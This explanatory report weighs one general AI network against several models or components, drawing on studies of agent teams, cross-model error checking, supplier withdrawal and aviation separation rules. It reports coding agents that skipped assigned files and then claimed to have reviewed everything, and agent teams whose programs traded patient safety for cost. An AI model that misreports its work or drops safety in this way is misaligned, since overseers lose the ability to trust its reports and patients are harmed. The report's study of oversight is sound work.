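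Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared having one model review work twice with having two different models review it once each. The work consisted of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by an Anthropic model, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Anthropic model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also could not verify the records of the Anthropic model's reviews, so the study is weak evidence for mixing models.

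Even two very different networks will make the same mistake if they both rely on the same false information. If a published table swaps the doses of two drugs, every model that relies on the table will be wrong, but an assay would not repeat the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this kind of shared information as the central difficulty in checking agents' work.

Suppose the assay missed 20% of errors, for reasons unrelated to why the network missed them. It would then miss 20 of the 100 errors that the network's check had let through. Another leading model that missed only 10% of errors overall would miss 60 of those 100 if its misses had a correlation of 0.56 with the first network's. New evidence can therefore catch more of the remaining errors than a second network can, even when the test that provides it is less accurate. The hospital has even less need of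 another network's opinion where a program such as Lean can check the result.

An agent's report that it has checked something also needs outside confirmation. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, in 68% of runs in one experiment, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the skipped files. An ordinary program could have recorded which files each agent opened.

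### Testing and limiting a component

Drexler argued in 2019 that developers can make AI safer by building it from components they can test and restrict. They can test a vision or planning component in several settings and reuse it unchanged. They can choose what it learns from, keep it too small to store much, and restart it from a saved state so that it retains nothing from its last job. They can do all this without understanding how the network works inside. The hospital's binding model, for example, cannot reveal a patient's name because it never receives one.

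A single general network can have some of these limits too. Its owner can leave the parameters unchanged and start each job with an empty context. The hospital can run a copy that receives only chemical structures. But every copy contains whatever the network learned in training, so if the developers trained it on confidential records, limiting its context may not keep those records secret.

The safety advantages Drexler describes depend on keeping the services separate. Shah objected that services become more opaque as developers integrate them, which also makes malicious behaviour harder to notice. Keeping the parts separate would reduce accuracy by different amounts in different systems, and for the weather system Aardvark the loss would have been small. A forecaster might accept that loss in exchange for parts that engineers can test one at a time, but a company in a close race with competitors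 might not.

Testing components separately is also less useful if one of them does most of the thinking, as Ngo and Soares expected. It can also miss problems that arise only when the components work together. Drexler acknowledged that combinations of services might develop unintended behaviour, and that no sharp line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

### Why teams of agents acted less safely

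Researchers have since found that agents can behave acceptably alone but worse in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a programmer. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five models.

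One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to try to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. At an average cost of $1,000 per patient, a program could treat at most 14 patients, so it could catch at most half of the cases. Catching 27 would raise the average to at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured how much weight the agents gave to safety when it conflicted with cost.

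With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

In another task, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer who tests a single agent, or a team on one task, therefore learns little about how a team will behave on another task.

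#### Nobody responsible for the whole

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice missed cases, or fix the ones they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. In the news task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers only observed the behaviours, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

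Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. The table shows how many percentage points higher the safety score was under each arrangement than with an ordinary team, across all five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

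| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Team with safety lead only | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with document only | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |

The safety lead partly undoes the division of labour, because one agent can again examine and change the whole program. The ordinary teams lacked an agent responsible for the result. They did not lack ability or a different kind of model, since all the agents used the same network. The hospital would run the same risk if its reading, records and statistics agents each did their own job correctly but none checked whether the recommended drug was safe.

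#### One agent for everyone, or one each

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent, when the users wanted different things. Their 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue of software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. They measured how well the group did overall, which measures safety only indirectly.

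The clinic was fully booked, so the agents had to move routine patients to make room for urgent ones. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, a single Opus 5 agent succeeded in 84.6% of cases and a team in 70.2%. With GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 92.6% and 56.9%. Information lost in handoffs explains only part of this gap. In 80% of the Opus 5 teams' failed cases, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but the team still had not booked the appointment.

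New instructions more than closed the gap by requiring agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on what they heard from other callers such as relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent under the original instructions. The single agent might also have improved with the new instructions, but the result shows that separate agents can do well.

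Agents sometimes did better with shared records alone than when they could also send messages. Opus 5 agents that could read the same patient notes succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they could not message one another, and in 69.5% when they could.

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the request was in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then added a simple program outside the network that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. When they reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed, 73.1% succeeded with the program and 45.5% without it.

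Neither study tested the narrow, separately trained components that Drexler had in mind. The studies are evidence against the idea that dividing work among safe agents automatically makes the whole system safe, but not against giving a binding model only the information it needs.

### When a supplier withdraws a model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reported that October. The models became available again on 1 July. A hospital that relied on one of them for its whole drug project would have had to stop work for 19 days or move to another model.

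Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable for 19 days a year. If their interruptions are unrelated, both will be unavailable at the same time for only about one day a year. But a government can restrict several suppliers for the same reason. Lawfare also reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A model that the hospital has already downloaded and can run on its own computers would be a more independent backup.

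The risk that a supplier will withdraw its model is a reason for the hospital to keep a second network idle as a backup, but not to divide the work between the two. The hospital would need to store its papers, notes and results in files that either network could read, because a summary inside one supplier's system might disappear along with the model.

The laboratory also needs an interface that works with more than one model. Zhu and Cai describe a software standard, previewed by Anthropic in August 2026, through which different models could operate many kinds of programmable device. They caution that such standards make systems easier to connect but don't make it safe to delegate work to them. The hospital would still have to test a replacement model, since instructions that suited the old model might not suit the new one.

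Even an ordinary update can make some abilities worse if one network does everything. Suppose the hospital relies on 50 of the network's abilities, and an update has a 2% chance of making each of them worse. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one ability gets worse is about 64%, so the hospital has to test all 50. If it instead replaces a separate binding model, it needs to test only the binding estimates and whatever depends on them. Modules keep this advantage however capable the general network becomes, though automated testing could make it less important.

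### Data, instruments and permissions

Making a network more capable does not give it permission to read patient records, see a drug company's failed experiments or operate another laboratory's machines. Zhu and Cai distinguish a model's ability from its authority to act, and even a weak model can have far too much access. They suggest that a laboratory system restricted to approved procedures, with physical safety locks, may be more trustworthy than an agent that seems less consequential but has unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

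The hospital can set such limits without using several networks. One general model could read the papers freely but need the pharmacologist's approval before ordering an assay. If the patient records must stay on site, the hospital can run a copy of the model on its own computers and send out only the results. The copy has its own context and permissions but the same parameters as the original.

Private data leads to a different network only when its owner uses it for training. A drug company might train a specialist network on its failed experiments and sell the network's answers while keeping the data and parameters secret. Or the company could contribute an expert to a shared network, as FlexOlmo allows.

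These divisions come from contracts and laws, not from the structure of the research. A company that owned the general model, the laboratory and the data could merge parts that its competitors have to keep separate. Ownership may therefore explain why many systems stay divided without showing that the division produces better science.

### What aviation rules require

Regulators sometimes require separation. Under section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour. If one network controlled an aircraft and its failure alone could cause a crash, the design would not comply, however rarely the network failed.

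A backup meets the requirement only if it is sufficiently independent. Suppose each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in ten billion, which is low enough. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both, the chance is about one in 100 million, which is ten times too high. Two copies of the same network could easily share such a cause. The backup could instead be a simpler program or a mechanical system, which might be easier to certify.

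Section 25.1309 governs only the finished aircraft, so one network could in principle design both the flight computer and its backup. But DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, also covers development. For the most critical software, it requires someone other than the developer, or an equivalent tool, to do much of the verification. The standard was written for human developers, so regulators would have to decide whether another copy of the same network counts as someone else. The evidence that models tend to accept their own errors is a good reason to decide that it doesn't.

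### Which reasons call for a second network

A hospital could meet most of these needs with a system that is still monolithic in the strict sense, where one trained network does all the reasoning. The table lists what has to be separate for each purpose and when a separate network is needed.

| Purpose | What has to be separate | When another network is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | A source of evidence that the network did not use | When no experiment or program can test the result |
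| Making someone responsible for safety | Authority over the whole result | Not needed: a person or another agent on the same network can do this |
| Keeping information from a component | Contexts and passwords | When the information is in the network's training data |
| Updating one ability without disturbing the rest | The component that provides the ability | When ordinary software cannot provide it |
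| Continuing after a supplier withdraws a model | Files and tools that other models can use | Always, though it can stay idle until then |
| Using data or instruments that belong to others | Permissions and records of use | When the owner trains a model on private data and will not share it |
| Preventing a single failure from causing a disaster | A backup that fails for different reasons | When no simpler backup can do the job |
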